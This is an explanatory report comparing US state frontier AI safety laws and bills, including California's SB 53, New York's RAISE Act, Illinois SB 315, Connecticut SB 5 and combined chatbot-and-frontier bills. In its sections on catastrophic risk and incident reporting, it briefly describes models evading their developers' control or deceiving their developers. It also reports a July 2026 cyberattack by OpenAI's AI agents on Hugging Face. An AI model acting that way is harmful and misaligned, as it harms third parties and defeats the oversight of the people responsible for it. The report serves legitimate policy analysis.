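# Frontier AI safety bills in US states beyond California and New York

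## What did California and New York enact that other states could copy?

A frontier AI safety law places duties on the few companies that train the most powerful AI models, to prevent rare but very large harms. The standard examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack without supervision. Congress has not passed such a law. California enacted the first state version, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and legislators in other states have since borrowed from both.

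Both laws work mainly through disclosure. Developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risk, and they answer to the state if they break their own rules, but no state official approves a model before its release. This is much milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it a year later.

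### Which developers the laws cover

The California law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) and the final text of the New York law (New York State Senate, 2026) share their definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

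Suppose a startup uses 7 × 10^25 operations on its main training run and another 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Both laws count the total, 1.1 × 10^26, so the startup is a frontier developer. But it earned only $200 million last year, so it is not a large frontier developer. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish any risk assessment.

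The compute threshold will cover more companies over time. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The California legislature expected something like this and told the California Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year. The department's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited public comments until June 2026, and the department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. A state that copies the threshold now may therefore adopt a number that California is about to revise, although the legislature would have to vote on any revision.

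New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A state with no AI laboratories can copy that clause to regulate companies based elsewhere.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

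The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover job losses, bias, or the effects of chatbots on children.

### The duties

The main duty in both laws is for large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it then takes, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Developers choose their own thresholds, because neither legislature decided how safe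 a model has to be, but they must then keep to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding. New York asks for somewhat more detail, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A small developer's report needs little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently meet that last requirement by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluators took part. Large developers must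 also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

A critical safety incident is any of four events: theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception. California requires developers to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires them to report within 72 hours to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

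A recent case suggests that SB 53 sets a high bar for incident reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI describes a July 2026 cyberattack by hundreds of the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As worded, SB 53 requires a report of this kind of loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it qualifies as catastrophic harm, with damage above $1 billion, or as deception of the developer. A state that wanted reports of near misses would need a broader definition of a reportable incident.

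The two laws differ on whistleblower protection. California's protections, given in full in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

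Published summaries disagree about whether New York's law protects whistleblowers. METR's comparison lists the state's obligations as the same as California's, including whistleblower protections. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names New York as an exception. CSIS is correct, because the final text has no whistleblower section and only preserves rights that employees already have under other laws.

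Each state's attorney general enforces its law. California allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the imaginary startup above would have reporting duties but could not be fined for neglecting them. New York expressly denies members of the public a right to sue under the act, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. However, a California employee who suffers retaliation can go to court for an injunction and recover legal fees.

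Older laws remain available too. The caption of the complaint against OpenAI cites California's general statutes on unfair competition and nuisance.

New York also created a register. Large frontier developers must file with the new office a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contact persons, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a clause-by-clause comparison, lists the filing and the fee only for Illinois, but section 1428 of the New York act contains both. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could tighten its law without new legislation.

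### The New York text that did not survive

The RAISE Act began as a much stricter bill, and legislators in other states can copy its earlier versions as easily as the final one. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, and Assembly Member Alex Bores led it in the Assembly. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists 17 Senate sponsors, two of them Republicans.

The March draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly third-party audit. An outside body would see the developer's unredacted records, judge its compliance with the law and sign a report, which the developer would publish with redactions. The draft also protected employees who disclosed dangers. The version the legislature passed on 12 June 2025, which the New York State Senate printed as S 6953-B, contains neither provision, although CSIS and others sometimes give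 the impression that the audit lasted until the governor's rewrite. CSIS reports that California legislators likewise added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage.

The June text did keep its ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Unlike a duty to publish, this ban would have let the attorney general go to court over the release itself.

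| | RAISE, March 2025 draft | RAISE, June 2025 text | RAISE, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heavier duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly third-party audit | Yes | No | No | No |
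| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The change from cost to revenue determines which developers have the full set of duties. If the startup with $200 million in revenue had spent $300 million on computing power for its frontier models, the June text would have made it a large developer with every duty in the bill. Under the final text it has only the light duties. This case is plausible because investors often fund AI companies well ahead of their sales. But a cost test weakens as computing gets cheaper, because a training run of the same size eventually falls below the dollar threshold.

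In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Bores negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the California law and kept a few of New York's own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's opening proposal as a complete rewrite that legislative leaders then strengthened.

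### How a state bill lives or dies

Bills in other states generally follow a path similar to these two. A legislator introduces a bill, and the leadership sends it to a committee. If the committee never votes on it, the bill usually goes no further, and most bills fail this way. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes on it. The process then repeats in the second chamber, which every state but Nebraska has.

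Both chambers must pass identical wording. If the second chamber changes a bill, the first can agree to the changes. This happened with SB 53. The Senate passed it in May 2025, the Assembly passed an amended version on 12 September, and the Senate then accepted the changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan. If the first chamber refuses, the two can appoint a conference committee, a small group of members from both chambers who agree on one text and send it back to each chamber for a final vote. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

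Many bills fail because time runs out rather than because opponents defeat them. Many legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and a bill still pending when the session ends fails for that year. Some states run two-year sessions and let unfinished bills carry over from the first year to the second. After the second year, a sponsor has to introduce a new bill.

New York also uses chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass another to change it. Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (KPMG gives 16 December, but Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and BillTrack50 give the 19th). The amending bill followed on 8 January 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, it passed the Senate Rules Committee 19 to 0, the full Senate 58 to 1, and then the Assembly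 on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, exactly one year after California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. However, WRFA, a local radio station, reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) that developers register from November 2026. The state may have opened its register early, but the act itself contains no earlier date.

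### Preemption

Federal law can also displace a state law after it has passed, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. States can preempt local rules in a similar way. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

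How much state law a federal law would override depends on the type of preemption. Floor preemption overrides only weaker state rules, so a federal requirement to report critical safety incidents within seven days would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. Ceiling preemption also bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, so it would override New York's deadline too, and no other state could enact a deadline shorter than seven days.

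Under both laws, the state's agency may designate a federal incident-reporting requirement that is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. Developers can then choose to satisfy the state's requirement by declaring that they will follow the federal one, though in New York they must still send the state copies of their reports. This option covers only incident reports.

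## Which other states have taken up frontier AI bills, and where does each stand?

Legislators in at least six other states proposed frontier AI safety laws in their 2025 and 2026 sessions: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Only Illinois has enacted one, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Massachusetts could still enact one. Both of its chambers passed a bill with frontier AI duties in July 2026, and a conference committee has until 5 January 2027 to settle the wording. Connecticut adopted only the California law's whistleblower protections, as part of a 74-page act on online safety.

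The six-state figure counts states with bills that would require frontier developers to act on catastrophic risk, such as by publishing a safety framework, reporting critical safety incidents or hiring an auditor. Bills that only protect employees, offer companies immunity or order a study do not count. Versions of the same bill in both chambers count as one proposal.

These nine proposals come from three lists. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers only five states. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers the whole country but dates from early in the year. The CSIS list is shorter still. No list has all nine, and all three could have missed a bill that drew little notice.

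| Kind | State | Bill | Majority party where the bill began | Text it follows | Furthest stage or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of SB 53 | Illinois | HB 4799 / SB 3312 | Democratic | SB 53 | Failed |
| Near-copy of SB 53 | Illinois | SB 315 | Democratic | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, plus a yearly third-party audit | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Near-copy of SB 53 | Massachusetts | S 2630, then a section of H 5576 / S 3228 | Democratic | SB 53, with audits and outside evaluations in the later bill | Passed both chambers; in conference |
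| Descendant of the original RAISE Act | Illinois | HB 3506 | Democratic | Close to the March 2025 RAISE draft | Failed |
| Descendant of the original RAISE Act | Michigan | HB 4668 | Republican | Close to the March 2025 RAISE draft | Pending |
| Combined bill | Illinois | HB 4705 / SB 3261 | Democratic | Frontier and child-protection duties | Failed |
| Combined bill | Nebraska | LB 1083 | Republican, in an officially nonpartisan legislature | Frontier and child-protection duties | Not enacted |
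| Combined bill | Tennessee | HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Republican | Frontier and child-protection duties | Stalled |
| Combined bill | Utah | HB 286 | Republican | Frontier and child-protection duties | Stalled |
| Outside the count | Connecticut | SB 5 | Democratic | Whistleblower section of SB 53 | Signed 27 May 2026 |
| Outside the count | Illinois | SB 3444 | Democratic | Conditional immunity from lawsuits | Failed |
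| Outside the count | Vermont | H.341 | Democratic | Its own text | Died in a House committee |

The sponsors come from both parties. Daniel Didech, who introduced HB 4705 in Illinois, is a Democrat, while Doug Fiefia in Utah and Sarah Lightner in Michigan are Republicans. But the only states that have enacted frontier AI bills are California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, where Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers.

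### Three kinds of bill

The near-copies adopt California's definitions and its main requirement, a published safety framework. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that Massachusetts S 2630 reproduces the California text. The Illinois bills HB 4799 and SB 3312 copied even parts of SB 53 that have little to do with catastrophes. They would have required a state agency to review the definitions, as California does, and would have set up a consortium to plan ILCompute, a public cloud computing service modeled on California's CalCompute. The House bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, and the Senate bill would have sent them to the state's emergency management agency. Both would have exempted information about critical safety incidents from public-records requests.

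Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 resemble New York's RAISE Act as it stood in March 2025. Both require the yearly third-party audit that New York later dropped. HB 3506 would also have made developers publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. The similar wording does not prove that either bill was copied from New York's, since bills in several states can share a drafter.

A bill that combines frontier duties with child-protection duties for chatbots covers a wider range of companies. According to Steptoe, the Illinois version would have required "large chatbot providers" as well as frontier developers to publish a safety plan. Under such a bill, a company that runs a popular chatbot on another company's frontier model, but trains none itself, would have duties that it does not have under SB 53.

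### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut passed its law after three years of argument. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, wanted a broad AI statute, and a version nearly passed in 2024 before Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. The next attempt, SB 2, passed the Senate in 2025 but failed after another veto threat, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* recounts. In 2026 Maroney and Lamont compromised on a set of narrower rules, SB 5, which the Senate approved by 32 votes to 4 in April. The bill won final passage on 1 May and Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026).

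Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contains about five pages of frontier AI provisions, with an effective date of 1 October 2026. It covers any company doing business in the state that trains, or intends to train, a frontier model, and it uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

A frontier developer may not have a policy or contract that allows it to punish any employee for using the state's existing whistleblower statute, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to a public body. It also may not have one that allows it to punish "covered employees", the safety staff whom California also protects, for reporting an issue that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

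If a safety researcher warns a manager that the company's next model could help someone make a nerve agent, the researcher's job makes the warning a covered report. Section 2 probably does not protect a salesperson who gives the same manager the same warning, because the salesperson is not a covered employee and has not reported lawbreaking to a public body.

Read literally, the section bans policies and contracts that permit retaliation but does not directly ban an individual act of retaliation. A developer that dismissed a safety researcher without relying on any written rule might argue that it had not violated section 2, though a court could well reject that narrow reading.

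The act's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the one in California and New York. It leaves out the case of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which appears in the New York State Senate text. An employee who reported that a model was escaping control would therefore need to connect the danger to a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime. The act covers employees whose job is to manage loss of control, but it does not clearly protect the warning they are most likely to give.

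By 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must open an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give "reasonable updates" to people who use it, whereas California requires monthly updates. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or a yearly letter that employees acknowledge.

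Connecticut's maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of the maximum under SB 53. But its fines apply to every frontier developer, so a startup with $200 million in revenue could face a penalty there that it wouldn't face in California. The attorney general can also ask for a court order, which stays in force while the company appeals. Section 2 gives employees no right of their own to sue, but it leaves other legal remedies in place.

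Connecticut's SB 5 protects people who raise an alarm about a frontier model, but it does not require the company to look for the danger. Section 2 contains no duty to write a safety framework, report an incident or hire an auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, read the act the same way. Other descriptions make it sound like a frontier safety law. Settra (2026), in *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026*, reported that it would impose "safety requirements" on frontier developers, and *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts it as regulating them.

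### Other bills outside the count

Vermont's H.341 predates most of the bills in the table. Representative Monique Priestley introduced it in February 2025, before California or New York had settled on a text. BillTrack50 (2025) lists seven other Democrats and one independent as co-sponsors. The bill concerned developers and deployers of "inherently dangerous" AI systems. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025) defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for use in the state. That definition has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers far more than frontier developers.

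H.341 mentions powerful general-purpose models, which it calls "dual-use foundational models". Its definition opens much like that of "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note that the bill mixed the risks of foundation models with those of automated decisions about individuals, two subjects that other states usually handle in separate bills. The House commerce committee held a hearing on 1 April 2025 but never sent the bill to the floor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) marks it as dead.

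Senator Bill Cunningham's bill in Illinois, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have freed a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing would have been optional, but developers that did not publish would have remained open to lawsuits. People harmed by a careless developer that had published both documents would have had no claim against it. Developers could also have qualified for the protection by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

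Virginia's 2026 law, HB 797 / SB 384, directs a legislative commission to study whether the state could set up a system of "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check AI systems against best-practice standards. The law places no duty on developers.

New Jersey has two proposals with similar-sounding aims. BillTrack50's *NJ S1802* (2026) describes one that would require every "artificial intelligence company" to run yearly safety tests and report the results to the state. The definition includes any private entity or public agency that uses AI in New Jersey, so a town library with a chatbot would have to test it every year. The bill covers AI in general and does not focus on frontier models.

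The other proposal, A5275 and its Senate twin S4446, is harder to classify. Its title, as listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026), requires "certain artificial intelligence developers" to make disclosures to the attorney general, which could mean frontier developers or a much larger group. Legislators introduced both versions in June 2026 and referred them to committee. FastDemocracy's *A 5275* (2026) shows no later action on the Assembly version. If the bill covers frontier developers and catastrophic risk, New Jersey would be the seventh state on the list.

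### Why published counts differ

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* is inconsistent about New Jersey. A map caption lists California, New York and New Jersey as the states that have passed AI safety laws, but the article's text says Illinois would become the third state to enact one, after California and New York.

The caption may come from Assembly Resolution 158, which urged generative AI companies to make voluntary commitments to protect whistleblowers. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 30 January 2025, according to Plural's *AR 158* (2024), and Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* lists it among state AI measures. As a one-chamber resolution, it does not bind companies or go to the governor, and New Jersey has no frontier AI safety law.

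Trackers also differ on which bills belong on the list. CSIS names Illinois SB 315 and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills alongside the California and New York laws but omits the combined bills, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan include. MultiState leaves out Connecticut when it ranks Illinois third. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted bills from the 2025 session by main focus and put 2.9% of them, or six or seven bills, under "frontier/foundation" and another 5.4% under "AI safety". A combined bill can fit either category or count as a chatbot bill, so careful counters can reach different totals.

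### How frontier bills compare with other AI bills

Totals for all AI bills have the same problem. For 2025, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 1,208 bills in 50 states, 145 of which became law. This count includes budget items, study committees, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. The National Conference of State Legislatures found 589 bills that concerned the private sector. Gluck and colleagues counted only bills likely to create real work for companies that build or use AI, and found 210 in 42 states. Even the number of enacted laws varies. Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, reports 159 for 2025.

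Engine puts the 2026 total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Using the broad counts for both years, the nine frontier proposals are about one in 300 AI bills. Federal officials who oppose state AI laws tend to cite the large totals. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of 1,200 bills and fifty states going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies objected in *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) that only 26 of the AI laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. That figure is a much better guide to what companies have to comply with, since most bills never pass and many that do concern only government agencies.

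Chatbot bills have grown much faster than frontier bills. In 2025 Gluck and colleagues classed 3.8% of the bills they categorized as chatbot bills, only slightly more than they classed as frontier bills. By early 2026 legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 chatbot bills, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. By July, Babwah Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 enacted laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Republicans held the governorship and legislature in eight of the states that enacted these laws, and Democrats held both in six.

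## Who wrote the bills, and how did the same text reach several states?

Legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois introduced combined bills in early 2026 with so much wording in common that they very probably came from one draft. On the public record, nobody has claimed to have written it. The most likely source is two nonprofits, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, which had championed California's SB 53 and hired lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee around the time the bills appeared there. The evidence for this comes from lobbying records and the bills themselves, including some of their mistakes.

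### A second plan, for children

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework on ten topics. The combined bills keep all ten, some word for word, and add a child protection plan covering seven more. The company must explain how it assesses the risk to minors, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside parties to check the work, which standards it follows, when it updates the plan, how it responds to incidents, and how it makes sure its staff carry out the plan.

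The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and the Tennessee bill summarized in Legilist's *HB 1898* (2026) call for two separate documents. The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* call for one joint plan, in which each company covers only the topics that apply to it. Illinois had two copies of its bill, SB 3261 in the Senate and HB 4705 in the House.

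| As introduced | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Illinois SB 3261 / HB 4705 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must plan for child safety | Large frontier developers that run a covered chatbot | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers |
| Who must report critical safety incidents | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
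| Who receives the reports | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| New right for employees to sue | Yes | Yes | None in Legilist's summary | No |
| Maximum fine, large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, large chatbot provider | None | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
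| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky models | No | No | No | Yes |

All four bills define a covered chatbot as a service that uses a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) to hold humanlike conversations with ordinary people, that minors are foreseeably likely to use, and that has at least one million monthly active users. Companion apps fit this definition, as do general assistants such as ChatGPT and perhaps a large retailer's customer-service bot. The million users can live anywhere, so a service with a few hundred users in Nebraska could qualify there.

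The bills define a child safety risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human had done it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Coaching a suicidal fourteen-year-old in methods of self-harm would meet this test, but giving a teenager poor homework advice would not.

Bos (2026) objected to this wording in *Letter of Opposition*, written to a Tennessee Senate committee on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, but Bos argued that a family suing a chatbot company for negligence could use the company's own published plan as evidence of what it knew and what it had promised. That prediction seems right. Whether this is a defect depends on one's view of lawsuits, since a company that expects its plan to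 be used in court has a reason to follow it, but also a reason to keep it vague.

Bos also raised a constitutional objection. A plan that explains how a company judges dangerous capabilities goes beyond plain facts, and the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra* made it harder for states to compel that kind of speech. The objection applies beyond Tennessee, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the same explanation.

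### A chatbot company that trains no frontier model

Suppose a company earns $60 million a year from a companion app with three million monthly users. The app runs on a model the company licenses from a frontier laboratory. The company has no duties under SB 53.

It would have none under the Utah bill either. The bill requires a child protection plan only from large frontier developers that operate a covered chatbot themselves, so it would cover OpenAI but not most companion apps.

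In Nebraska the company would be a "large chatbot provider", because it offers a covered chatbot in the state and has annual revenue of at least $25 million. It would have to publish the parts of the plan that deal with children. Each time it put a new or substantially modified model into the app, it would have to publish a summary of its child safety assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. If the app behaved toward a minor in a way that met the test above, the company would have 15 days to tell the attorney general. It could not mislead the public about these risks or punish employees who reported them. It would have no duties concerning biological weapons or loss of control. Each violation could cost it up to $50,000.

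The $50,000 figure is 0.2% of the $25 million annual revenue threshold. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is also 0.2% of $500 million, so the drafters may have scaled one figure from the other.

The Tennessee and Illinois bills have a gap in their definition of a child safety risk, which covers only a frontier developer's model "when used as part of a covered chatbot operated by the frontier developer". The company in the example is not a frontier developer, so under a literal reading its app cannot pose a child safety risk, however it behaves. The company would still have to publish a plan for managing that risk. In Illinois it would never have a child safety incident to report, because the bill defines one as death or bodily injury resulting from a child safety risk. Tennessee avoids this problem because, according to Legilist's summary, its definition of an incident refers directly to the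 chatbot's behavior. A court would probably look for a reading that gave the chatbot rules some effect, but a company's lawyers would start with the literal one. Nebraska's definition of a child safety risk covers any covered chatbot, so it does not have this gap.

If the startup from the earlier example, with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue, also ran a popular chatbot, Nebraska would require it to publish a plan for protecting teenagers from the chatbot. It would not have to publish a plan for preventing the same model from helping someone build a weapon.

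### Incident reports

The combined bills cover more incidents than SB 53. In California, a developer must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. The combined bills require a report of any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and of any accidental release. They also require a report when a loss of control "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even if it harms nobody.

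The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows the difference. Utah's bill would have taken effect on 6 May 2026. Had the legislature enacted it as introduced, OpenAI would have had 15 days to decide whether the attack revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and, if so, to report it. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed no such risk, but the reporting threshold would have been lower than SB 53's.

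The bills borrow California's 24-hour deadline for emergencies and its quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments. Members of the public could also report incidents.

Of the four bills, Illinois's is the narrowest on incidents involving children. If a chatbot caused a minor severe emotional distress but no physical injury, the incident would be reportable under the other three bills but not under the Illinois bill.

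### Whistleblowers

The four bills differ more on whistleblowers. Utah's would protect anyone who works for a frontier developer of any size, whatever their job, whereas SB 53 protects only safety staff. An employee who suffered retaliation would have up to four years to sue for reinstatement and double back pay. To be protected, however, the employee would have to send the warning to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in writing and by the office's procedures, or use the company's internal channel. An email to a federal agency would not count. An employee who sued without a reasonable basis could also have to pay the employer's legal costs.

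Nebraska's bill covers warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and managers, and it also protects job applicants. But it defines an employee as someone who works for a large frontier developer or a large chatbot provider, so the startup's safety researchers would have no protection unless the startup also ran a big enough chatbot.

The Illinois bill would bar frontier developers and large chatbot providers from making rules or contracts that stop employees from using the state's existing Whistleblower Act. It would also require large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates, but it would not create a new right to sue. Legilist's summary of the Tennessee bill doesn't describe a whistleblower section, but it mentions that the attorney general may pass on "reports from employees".

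### The audit in the Illinois bill

The Illinois bill would require large frontier developers to hire a reputable outside auditor once a year. The auditor would assess whether the company had followed its plan, whether any part of the plan was too vague to tell, whether the redactions in its published documents were reasonable, and whether any of its public statements might be false or misleading. The auditor would need staff or contractors with expertise in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of AI models, and the company would have to give the auditor whatever it reasonably needed.

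The question about vagueness matters most, because developers write their own plans and can comply with a plan that commits them to nothing. But a company would not have to publish the Illinois audit report, only keep it for five years and show it to the attorney general on request. New York's March 2025 draft would have required developers to publish theirs. The Illinois audit also covers only large frontier developers, so no auditor would check a chatbot company's child protection plan.

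The Illinois bill would also ban a large frontier developer from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The developer's plan would have to be good enough to prevent such a risk if the company followed it. The ban is close to the one that Governor Hochul's rewrite removed from the RAISE Act, but it goes further by covering models that a company uses only internally.

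None of the other three bills requires an audit or includes a ban. Bos complains in the letter of "third-party audit requirements" in the Tennessee bill, but as Legilist describes it, the bill only requires a company to explain how it uses outside parties to assess risk and how far they took part. The strictest version appeared in the only one of the four states with a Democratic majority, so the drafters may have adjusted a common text to what each legislature might accept, though nothing in the documents confirms this.

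### Why the bills join catastrophes and children

Bills about chatbots and children were popular by the start of 2026, as the counts above show, while catastrophic risk remained a specialist subject. The Tennessee sponsors, Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary, both Republicans, presented their bill as a response to harm that had already happened. The announcement in the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* opens with children and families, and the Memphis Flyer described the bill almost entirely as a child safety measure. Nebraska's legislative findings mention both "grave and catastrophic risks" and "recent events" involving minors.

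The Utah sponsor, Doug Fiefia, relied on a poll. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, but the survey found that 90% supported requiring AI developers to adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". A voter who cared only about children and one who cared only about bioweapons would both have answered yes, so the result doesn't show how many wanted the frontier AI half of the bill. That ambiguity is rather the purpose of combining the two subjects, since the less familiar one can share the support for the more familiar one.

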